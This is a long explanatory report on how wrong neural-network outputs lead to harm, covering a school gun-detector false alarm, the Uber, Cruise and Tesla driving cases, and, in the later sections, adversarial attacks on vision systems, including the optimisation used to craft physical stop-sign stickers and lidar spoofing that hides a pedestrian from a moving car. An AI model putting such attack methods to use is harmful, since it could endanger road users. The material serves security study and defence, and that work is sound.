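# Security consequences of wrong neural network outputs in driving and face recognition, and the repair of deployed models

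## How a wrong network output becomes a security failure

A deep neural network (DNN) is a mathematical function with many layers, whose numerical settings come from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Engineers use these networks to recognise things in images, such as a pedestrian in front of a car, a traveller's face at a passport gate, or a weapon on a school's security camera. Every such network sometimes gives wrong outputs. Most do no damage, because nobody acts on them or someone notices the mistake first. But sometimes a person or system, such as a police officer or a car's braking system, acts on a wrong output, and someone is injured, detained, or locked out of an account that a stranger now controls.

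Researchers have proposed dealing with such failures by repairing the deployed network. How much that would help depends on what happens between the wrong output and the harm. A false alarm at an American school in October 2025 is a useful example because officials published the times of events to the minute.

### The alarm at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, had been eating Doritos and was waiting with three friends for a ride home after football practice. At 7:04 p.m., Omnilert Gun Detect, a commercial program that searches the school's camera video for firearms, sent an alert. Police arrived nineteen minutes later. *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (Tsui and Sottile, CNN) reports that armed officers handcuffed Allen, searched him and found only an empty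 crisp bag on the floor nearby. Allen told a local station that an officer had pointed a gun at him and that he wondered whether he was about to die.

People checked the alert twice. Omnilert's staff checked it first and did not catch the error. The district had chosen to outsource the review of detections to the company, according to Conduit Street's *Safer Schools* (2023). In CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*, a company spokesperson said that the image closely resembled a gun and that staff verified it and forwarded it within seconds.

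According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a county police official had caught the error in the second check and cancelled the alert by 7:06. Under the district's rules, that should have ended the matter.

Police came anyway because the principal, Kate Smith, did not immediately realise that the security department had cancelled the alert, a district spokesperson said in Tsui and Sottile's report. At 7:17 she told the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who called the local precinct. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated and explained how she missed the cancellation, in findings the Baltimore Banner reported that November. Smith had opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused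 to enlarge the picture. A person zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook the second text, which announced the cancellation. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department.

The four students give a different account. In November 2026 they sued the district, the police and Omnilert, and their lawyer told WMAR-2 News, in *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*, that Smith had overridden the cancellation. The complaint, as summarised in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*, alleges that she opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation and sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. No court has ruled on any of this. Overlooking a cancellation and overriding it are very different accusations, but in both accounts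 a picture that the safety office had already dismissed reached armed officers through someone else's phone. The district describes its notifications to principals as being for awareness only, but in practice anyone who receives an alert about a gun can call for help.

Accounts also differ on what the software got wrong. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general concluded that the trigger was the position and angle of Allen's hand rather than the bag, with an unidentified item sticking out slightly beyond his fingers near his hip. A network outputs a score without reasons, so both explanations were inferred afterward.

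### From a score to an arrest

The events at Kenwood fall into seven steps. The same steps occur in driving and face recognition, but in those settings the human check may be a driver with a second to react, or there may be no human check.

| Step | What it is | At Kenwood |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The data that go into the network | A camera frame of a student's hand |
| Network output | A score for each kind of object | A high score for "firearm" |
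| Threshold | The score above which the system treats an output as a detection | Some value below that score |
| Decision rule | What the operator has laid down should follow a detection | Omnilert's staff review it, then the safety office validates or cancels it |
| Human check | A person compares the output with the image | Omnilert's staff pass it on; three officials cancel it |
| Action | What somebody, or some machine, then does | The principal tells the resource officer, who calls the precinct |
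| Harm | What the action costs | Police detain four teenagers with guns drawn |

A computer stores a camera frame as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each pixel. The network's first layer multiplies those numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule, such as setting negative sums to zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces one number, the class score, for each class, which is a category such as "firearm" or "phone". Designers usually scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1. The weights come from training, in which a program runs many labelled images through the network and, after each batch, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that brings the scores closer to the labels. Because no engineer writes down what a gun looks like, there is no faulty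 line of code to find and correct when the network scores a hand holding a snack as a pistol.

According to the complaint, the Kenwood alert carried a confidence rating of 90 per cent. That rating means a nine-in-ten chance that the student had a gun only if someone has checked alerts with the same score and found that nine in ten were right. Baltimore County's record gives little reason to assume this. The software has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023, and the inspector general found that fewer than 1 per cent of them required a call to the police, The Baltimore Banner reported. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports this as 99 per cent of alerts being false positives, which is less precise than the original finding, because an alert on a visiting officer's holstered pistol would be correct and still need no call. Even so,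 a principal who opened one of these alerts was very likely looking at something harmless.

An operator might run a detector like that because moving its threshold trades missed detections for false alarms. For example, a detector might score three pistols at 0.95, 0.80 and 0.55, and three harmless objects at 0.85, 0.60 and 0.30 (the numbers are invented). With the threshold at 0.9, it finds one pistol, misses two and raises no false alarms. With the threshold at 0.5, it finds all three pistols but raises two false alarms. No threshold gets everything right, because one of the harmless objects scores higher than two of the pistols. Reducing both kinds of error requires changing the scores, which means better images or a different model.

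Omnilert prefers false alarms to missed guns. The company told WMAR-2 News that its system sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. This seems reasonable, both because of the harm a shooting can do and because reviewers can cancel a false alarm but receive no alert about a gun the system missed.

But a low threshold does not guarantee detection. Antioch High School in Nashville also had Omnilert's software, which issued no alert before a gunman opened fire there. A survivor sued in May 2026. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Legal Brief*, the company says the gunman was not close enough to the cameras for an accurate read. If that is right, a lower threshold might well have made no difference, since a pistol that covers only a few pixels may score no higher than the wall behind it.

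The organisation, not the software, carries out the later steps in the table, and the district directed its remedies at those steps. It promised annual reminders about what the signals mean and told administrators to take their concerns directly to the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The inspector general recommended that the safety office reconsider how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and that executive staff and police train twice a year. These measures might have kept the police away from Allen, but they would not stop the detector from wrongly flagging another hand.

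The dispute about race also depends on whether it concerns the software's alert or the principal's decision to report it. Allen and his three friends are Black. The inspector general found no bias in the software, reasoning that it does not consider a person's race or gender and responds only to moving objects. That does not rule out bias, because a network that never receives a person's race can still make more mistakes with some people than with others if their skin or clothing changes the contrast between a hand and what it holds. Only a comparison of false-alarm rates between groups could settle the question. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, has also questioned whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys on the bench had been white, which no test of the software would answer.

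### Errors with and without an attacker

At Kenwood, Allen held a bag of crisps in an ordinary way and the network got it wrong. This was an unprompted error, meaning a wrong output on an input that nobody manipulated. An induced error is one that an attacker causes by altering the input on its way to the network, changing the scene in front of the camera, or slipping bad examples into the training data. Someone who wanted armed police at a school could induce an alarm like Kenwood's by working out which objects and grips set the detector off and then holding one up in view of a camera. The same fifteen people would get the same alert, with no sign that someone had caused the error deliberately.

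Unprompted errors and errors caused by an attacker differ mainly in how often they happen. A tester can estimate the rate of unprompted errors by running the network on many ordinary images, and the estimate will hold as long as the images in the field resemble those in the test. An attacker can supply images that don't resemble them. A network that errs on one ordinary frame in ten thousand may err every time on a frame designed to defeat it, so a low average error rate is weak evidence of how the system will perform against an attacker.

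For this reason engineers usually use *safety* for accidents and *security* for adversaries, and carmakers follow separate international standards for the two, ISO 26262 for functional safety and ISO/SAE 21434 for cybersecurity. Papers on model repair often use "security" for both. Here, a security failure means harm to people, property, liberty or access control that follows when a person or system acts on a wrong output, whether or not there was an attacker. This broad sense is reasonable because a wrongful arrest harms the person just as much when no attacker caused the error, and a repair changes the same weights in either case. However, the word can suggest an attacker where there was none.

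### Counting the harm

A short piece of accounting brings the steps together:

*expected harm = number of decisions × error rate × share of errors acted on × harm per error*

Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day and gets 0.01 per cent of them wrong, which is 100 wrong outputs a day. If a human check catches 95 per cent of these errors, the other five take effect each day and can cause damage. Halving the error rate would reduce that number to two and a half, and raising the catch rate from 95 to 99 per cent instead would reduce it to one.

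The first factor is easy to underrate. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says the county gets 12 false positives a day. He is a partisan, but the figure isn't absurd given the thousands of alerts on record. Spread over the more than 7,000 cameras that the district counts, it comes to one false alarm per camera roughly every 580 days. Most people would call such a camera reliable, but at that rate the district still gets a dozen false alarms a day, each of which gives something a chance to go wrong at a later step.

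Other systems rely much more on human checks. Baltimore City, a separate school district, uses Evolv entrance scanners, and officials described the results to a council committee in January 2026. About 30 per cent of 14,000 entries each morning trigger an alert, or some 4,200 alerts, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. Laptops, cans and drink containers cause nearly all of them. The scanners had detected no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one. A false alarm there usually causes a short delay and a look inside a bag, so the total harm can stay tolerable at an error rate that would be unacceptable if each alert summoned armed police.

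False alarms and missed detections need separate calculations because they differ greatly in their consequences and in how many of them a check can catch. For a system under attack, the formula should use the error rate the attacker can achieve, not the one from the test set.

Repairing a deployed model means changing the trained network to correct known wrong outputs without changing its other behaviour. At Kenwood, this would have meant altering the detector so that the one frame of Allen's hand scored below the threshold, while the detector still found every pistol it had found before.

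A repair lowers the error rate in the formula, but the harm need not fall in proportion, because reviewers are more likely to miss convincing errors than obvious ones. Omnilert's staff, for example, passed a picture that to them closely resembled a gun. Suppose that a repair to the invented system fixes 50 of its 100 wrong outputs a day, all from among the 95 that the check would have caught anyway. The error rate halves, but five errors a day still get through, the same number as before the repair.

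## Driving systems that misread the road without an attacker

At Kenwood, police arrived nineteen minutes after the alert, which gave three officials time to look at the picture and cancel the alert. A car at 45 mph covers 66 feet every second, so its software has to act on its input within a few seconds, and usually nobody reviews the output first.

In addition to scoring each kind of object, a driving system has to work out where every object is, how fast it is moving and where it will be in a few seconds. Engineers split this work into stages, and an error at one stage becomes the input to the next.

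### From the sensors to the brakes

In 2018, an automated driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing killed a pedestrian. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, described the system in detail in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to the report, the group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. These sensors carried out the first stage, sensing. If glare or fog spoils their data, every later stage has to work with what is left.

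Next, in detection, the software decides which patches of the data show objects. If it misses an object, the car plans its route as though that piece of road were empty. If it detects something that isn't there, the car may brake unnecessarily.

Classification gives the object a label, which in Uber's system was vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". The label matters mainly because the software uses it to predict how the object will move. Uber's software predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" as stationary.

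Tracking links an object's detections from one moment to the next, which gives its speed and direction. When tracking fails to link them, the system treats a person who has been walking across the road for three seconds as a new object.

Path prediction uses an object's label and track to produce its likely routes, and planning compares those routes with the car's own. A prediction error can be harmless or fatal depending on whether the predicted path falls inside or outside the car's lane. If the software wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stay one lane over, the planner finds no conflict and the car keeps its speed.

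Deep neural networks usually detect and label objects, and in newer systems they also do much of the prediction. Programmers write rules for handling the networks' output, such as when to discard an object's track or how hard the car may brake. The crash in Tempe, Arizona, involved both the networks and the rules.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue where there was no crosswalk. The Uber car was coming towards her in the right-hand lane, with its automated system driving and one employee behind the wheel. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The table is based on data the NTSB recovered.

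| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
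| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never labelled her a pedestrian. Uber had programmed it to ignore an object's tracking history whenever the label changed, so after each change the system treated her as a new object with no known movement and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough for a new track to form, the system assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along that lane. Both predictions placed her outside the car's path, although she was walking steadily into it.

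A test on separate images would have counted several wrong labels but missed the harm caused by switching between them, which made the software discard its record of her movement. Consistently labelling her a vehicle might not have saved her either, because the software would have kept predicting that she would follow the lane. Consistently labelling her a pedestrian might have, because Uber's software could predict a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, even though it assigned no expected destination to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

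The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then took no action for one second. Uber had added this delay, which it called "action suppression," because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, if the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

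### Whether braking would have been enough

The NTSB's figures make it possible to work out how much room the car had. At first detection it was about 350 feet (107 metres) from her and travelling at 44.3 mph, or 19.8 metres per second. A car braking steadily at a rate *a* from a speed *v* stops in a distance of

*v*² / 2*a*

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, at which a car travelling at 19.8 metres per second stops in 19.8² / 14 = 28 metres (92 feet). Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so reaching full braking took 1.4 seconds. That delay increases the stopping distance to about 41 metres (136 feet), and a full second of action suppression beforehand increases it to about 61 metres (200 feet). Even then, the car would have stopped 150 feet short of the pedestrian. Braking at a fifth of the force of gravity, about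 what a driver might use for a red light, would have been enough to avoid hitting her.

If the software had correctly predicted Herzberg's path 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at once, the car would just have stopped in time. From the recorded speeds, it was roughly 150 feet away at that point and needed about 137 feet to stop within Uber's limits. The software had already been detecting her for three seconds. Braking at first detection would have left ample room, but she was then over by the left-turn lanes, and a car that stopped for every object that far from its path would make little progress.

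The car was about 70 feet from the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking immediately at Uber's maximum would have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph, but Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, which would have kept it nearer 35 mph. Police found that the road surface allowed harder braking, at 0.92 g, which would stop the car from the speed it was travelling in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the pedestrian might well still have been hit, but probably at a much lower speed.

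The Volvo had factory-installed automatic emergency braking. Uber's system switched it off because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its own system active. In 17, the car missed her because slowing down gave her time to get out of its path. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph. These are a manufacturer's results for its own product, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. They still suggest that a simpler system than Uber's, braking 1.4 seconds before impact, could have avoided the collision or reduced the impact speed.

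### The person who was meant to intervene

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force, and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

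I think that verdict alone would let Uber off too lightly. The NTSB also named Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency as contributing factors. Automation complacency is the tendency of people to stop paying attention when they supervise a machine that nearly always works. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator but rarely checked the video. It had also removed the second employee from its test cars a few months earlier, and the NTSB found separately that this had taken away a safeguard.

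Before Uber resumed testing that December, it changed its software to keep an object's history when the label changed, allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and brake hard even when that could only soften a collision. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking on, put a second employee back in the car, and lowered the top speed to 25 mph. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. However, that version differed from the old one in both its classifications and its rules, so the simulation can't show how much a better classifier alone would have helped.

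### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, misread a collision that had already happened, whereas the software in Tempe predicted the collision too late. A human driver in San Francisco had struck a woman crossing the street and thrown her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

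Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash on Cruise's behalf, found that the software had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact. The car was programmed to clear the lane after some collisions and to stay put after others, and the mistake led it to pull over. That response is sensible after a scrape along the door, but it was dangerous here because a woman was under the car. A side camera still had her legs in view, but the software did not track them as part of a person.

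California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November, Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would remain stationary after a crash like this one. In its recall filing, the company estimated that without the change a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, which is so rare that testing may never reveal the failure.

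### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers and brakes while the driver remains responsible. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended the choice by arguing that when two kinds of sensor disagree, the car can't determine which is right. But glare, fog or dust can impair every sensor the system uses to detect the road.

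Tesla therefore added software to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether that software works. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* reports that the investigation began in October 2024 after four crashes, including one in which a Model Y killed a pedestrian. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers 3,203,754 vehicles and will assess whether the system can detect poor visibility and alert the driver with enough time to respond (NHTSA, 2026).

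By then NHTSA had counted nine crashes, including the fatal one. In those it had reviewed, FSD gave no warning that its cameras were impaired until immediately before the crash, according to the agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

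Undetected sensor failure is a different problem from a wrong label. Every sensor fails in some conditions, and a system that detects the failure can hand over to the driver. If the system doesn't detect it, even an attentive driver may not realise that the car is no longer detecting what is plainly visible through the windscreen, or that it was never going to brake.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The company has also announced a way of processing camera data that it says eliminates the effect of glare, but in March NHTSA did not know which cars had it.

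In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for everything connected with an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test the detection software, and what threshold it applied. NHTSA also asks Tesla to define "regressions", a word Tesla's engineers use often in their internal documents. In work on model repair, a regression is an output that was right before a change and wrong after it.

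NHTSA also raised Tesla's advertising with the company. Tesla's website says that FSD needs active supervision, but Musk replied to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and sunlight by writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Drivers who believe him have less reason to be ready to take over when the cameras fail.

Tesla did not immediately comment on the upgrade, Transport Topics reported. The company later asked for more time on eight of the questions, including those about the nine crashes and about regressions, and NHTSA gave it until 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, an engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall. It does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

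The investigation was still open in October 2026, when a Tesla drove into a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD engaged, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*. Nobody had independently confirmed that the system was on, and no evidence yet links the crash to poor visibility.

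Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles don't give a useful crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many miles those vehicles drove with FSD on in glare or fog. Nine is also probably an undercount, since Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that, in NHTSA's view, could have left some crashes unreported.

### Braking for nothing

Making a system quicker to brake also makes it more likely to brake when the road is clear. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars after receiving 354 complaints over nine months about sudden braking with driver assistance on. By May it had received 758. Complaints are a poor measure of how often the fault occurs, since many owners never file one and the agency doesn't verify each event, but they show that it was common enough to annoy and frighten people.

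When a car stops in traffic, the main danger is to whoever is following. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deadly cases in which Teslas were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons the cars were stopped from its reports, so neither case can be counted as a false alarm.

Uber's one-second delay in Tempe was meant to address this same problem of needless braking. After removing the delay, Uber reported no increase in needless hard braking, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, where a car has more time to confirm a hazard. NHTSA has asked Tesla whether each update meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility also caused the system to miss more real hazards.

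### What crash rates add

These cases all came to attention because something went badly wrong. They show how a system can fail, but not how often it does or whether human drivers would have done better over the same distance. The best evidence on these questions comes from Waymo's driverless robotaxis. Electrek (2026) cites a peer-reviewed study that found they had significantly lower crash rates than human drivers over 56.7 million miles.

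Kristofer Kusano and colleagues published that study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They compared Waymo's crashes with a human benchmark built from police crash records and traffic volumes in the cities where Waymo operates. They counted crashes regardless of fault, which is a sound choice because it includes cases where a robotaxi brakes for nothing and the car behind runs into it. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the benchmark, and 85 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death.

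The researchers work for Waymo, which is a reason to treat the result with care but not to dismiss it. Companies must report such crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check many of the figures. The human benchmark is harder to check because drivers often don't report minor crashes to the police. Researchers have to estimate the missing crashes, and the estimate affects the comparison. The estimate matters less for serious injuries, which rarely go unrecorded.

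Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.3 per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have about 0.7 fatal outcomes over 56.7 million miles. Whether Waymo's cars had none or one over that distance, the count would be almost no evidence of whether they kill fewer people. The study also doesn't establish the safety of other companies' systems, or of Waymo's own on roads and in weather where it had barely driven.

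A low overall rate can also hide a specific fault. Waymo recalled its software after its cars passed stopped school buses, a fault they had despite their good average. Cruise estimated that its own failure would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a study the size of Waymo's would be expected to contain between half an event and six, so an engineer looking for that fault would learn far more from the one crash in San Francisco than from the average.

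## Attacks that make driving systems misread the road

Waymo's crash study covered 56.7 million miles in which, as far as anyone knows, nobody tried to deceive the cars, so their good record is little evidence of how they would handle an attack. Since about 2017, researchers have tested driving software against altered signs, lasers, flashing lights and written messages. They have repeatedly shown that these can make a network's output wrong, but they disagree about how often a wrong output would make a car do something dangerous.

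### How an adversarial example works

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a network gives a wrong output. The attacker finds the change by optimisation, as in training, except that the program keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image until the wrong class gets a high score. For an image *x*, the attacker looks for the change *δ* that minimises

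*λ*‖*δ*‖ + *J*( *f*(*x* + *δ*), *t* )

Here *f* is the network and *t* is the class the attacker wants. The loss *J* measures how far the output is from *t*, ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the change, and *λ* sets how heavily that size counts. Raising *λ* makes the change harder to notice but less likely to work.

Small changes to an image can have a large effect on a network's output because the network adds up thousands of products of inputs and weights. Suppose a score depends on 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.02 in the direction that raises the score. Each shift adds only 0.0002, but together they add 2. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the score by about 0.02, a hundredth as much. A network that copes well with dirt and camera noise can therefore still fail on a pattern that an attacker computed for it.

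On a road, the attacker can't edit the pixels. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, set out what has to change. A car's distance and angle to a sign vary continuously, so a fine pattern that works from 5 feet may blur into a few pixels at 40. Sunlight and shade alter the colours, printers can't reproduce every colour, and the attacker has no control over the background. The pattern therefore has to work on average over many views *xᵢ* of the same sign:

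*λ*‖*M*·*δ*‖ + average over *i* of *J*( *f*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*M*·*δ*)), *t* )

The mask *M* confines the pattern to part of the sign, and *Tᵢ* moves and tilts the pattern to match each view. The full version also penalises colours that a printer can't produce. A pattern that still works under these constraints is usually bold enough for a person to see, so the team made theirs look like graffiti. Other researchers have printed such patterns on eyeglass frames to deceive face recognition.

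### From a laboratory stop sign to cars on sale

Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign so that a network would label it a 45 mph speed limit. They photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. One sticker design worked in every photograph, and another, which spelled out "love" and "hate", worked in two-thirds of them. The team then filmed the sign with a phone mounted on a car approaching at up to 20 mph. With the first design, the network classified 84.8 per cent of the sampled frames as a speed limit.

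These results are historically important, but the researchers had built the two classifiers they attacked and knew their weights. They also cropped every image by hand around the sign. When they cropped less precisely, the share of images that the main classifier labelled as a speed limit fell to 70 per cent on average, though it still failed to recognise the stop sign in 90 per cent of them.

A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene before labelling it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), Lu and colleagues reported that the altered signs did not fool the detectors available at the time. By December of that year, Eykholt's group had extended its attack method to YOLO, a widely used detector.

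Neither group had tested a car on sale. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) did, and reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest test so far in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in 2025. They tested four borrowed or rented cars. To protect the manufacturers, they disclosed only that the four were among these five: a 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and a 2024 Hyundai Tucson.

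The team rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, including Eykholt's. Carmakers keep their networks secret, so the researchers computed each pattern on two publicly available models and checked whether it also hid the sign from the cars. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limit signs, and one both, which made five pairings of car and sign. Testing each pairing with three attacks and two models gave 30 combinations, and the team ran each one three times.

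The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved a stop sign and the car that recognised both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent when the original papers transferred their attacks from one research model to another. These reported rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work on the cars. An attack with a reported rate of 89.8 per cent failed on all four cars, while Eykholt's, with a rate of 18.9 per cent, was one of the two that succeeded.

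The 6.67 per cent is a share of test combinations, not the chance that an attack on a random car would succeed. An attacker who knew which of the four models had failed the test could wait for that one. The cars moved at 5 mph across a rooftop car park in bright sun, and an attack counted as successful if the sign failed to appear on the driver's display when it should have, so the test didn't measure how an attack would affect driving.

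### What a car's memory of signs does to an attack

While investigating why so many attacks failed, Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept signs in memory after they were hidden. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. The car still treated the sign as present, and dropped a stop sign from the display only after passing that spot. Ordinary tracking usually keeps an undetected object for three seconds at most. Uber's software in Tempe was worse, because it discarded an object's history whenever the label changed.

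With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every point where the car might detect it. Divide the approach into *m* stretches, each just long enough for the car to detect and memorise a sign, and let *p* be the attack's success rate on each stretch. Then

*chance of hiding a real sign* = *p*ᵐ

*chance of making a fake sign appear* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

If *p* is 0.5 and there are five stretches, the attacker hides a real sign about 3 per cent of the time but gets a fake one accepted about 97 per cent of the time, because the car keeps any sign it has detected in memory, whether real or fake.

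Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to attacks on research models whose weights the attacker knew. Eykholt's stickers succeeded in an average of 56.8 per cent of frames but only 6.6 per cent of approaches. Another attack's success rate fell from 87.1 per cent of frames to 45.1 per cent of approaches, and the version that creates a fake sign reached 87.6 per cent of approaches. The rates for whole approaches are estimates from a formula that multiplies the rates for each stretch of the approach as though they were independent. In practice, a network that misreads a sticker at 20 metres will often misread it at 15 too, which would make hiding a sign easier, and faking one harder, than the estimates imply.

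Memory doesn't explain the differences between the cars, either. The only vulnerable car remembered signs, and the only car without a memory resisted every attack. I suspect that most patterns didn't carry over to the carmakers' networks, though nobody outside the companies can check. The team also tested only hidden signs on these cars, so the results don't show how the cars would respond to fake signs, which are the greater danger, judging by the formula.

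### Objects that lasers add or erase

If an attacker's laser sends a lidar a false echo at the right moment, the sensor records a point where there is nothing, and enough such points can look like a wall or a car. A large number of false pulses can also mask the true echoes, so that a real object disappears from the data.

For years, most of the evidence on lidar spoofing came from a single older sensor, the VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested nine lidars and found that key attack abilities assumed in earlier papers did not hold for the other eight. Many newer sensors vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker can't predict when a false echo should arrive. Some also give their pulses a fingerprint and reject echoes that lack it. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars interfering with one another, and the security benefit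 was a by-product. The study also found a way to erase objects that doesn't need exact timing, so it can work even when a sensor varies its pulse timing.

All this work used stationary or very slow targets. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, another NDSS 2025 paper, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues tested a moving car on a private road. A person drove the car, which had a lidar on its roof, at up to 60 km/h (37 mph) while roadside equipment aimed at the sensor from as far as 110 metres away. A pedestrian stood 2 metres to the side of the lane. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the detection software at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away.

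A car travelling at that speed needs about twenty metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the braking limit Uber had set in Tempe. That distance doesn't allow for reaction time or for the brakes to build up force, so a car that first detected someone in its lane twenty metres ahead would probably still hit them, though at a lower speed.

The team also tried a modified attack on a lidar with fingerprinting. At 60 km/h it hid the pedestrian completely beyond 40 metres, but its success rate was only 50 per cent between 20 and 30 metres. The detector found the pedestrian in only 49 per cent of cases at that closer range even without an attack, so the 50 per cent figure is weak evidence of the laser's effect.

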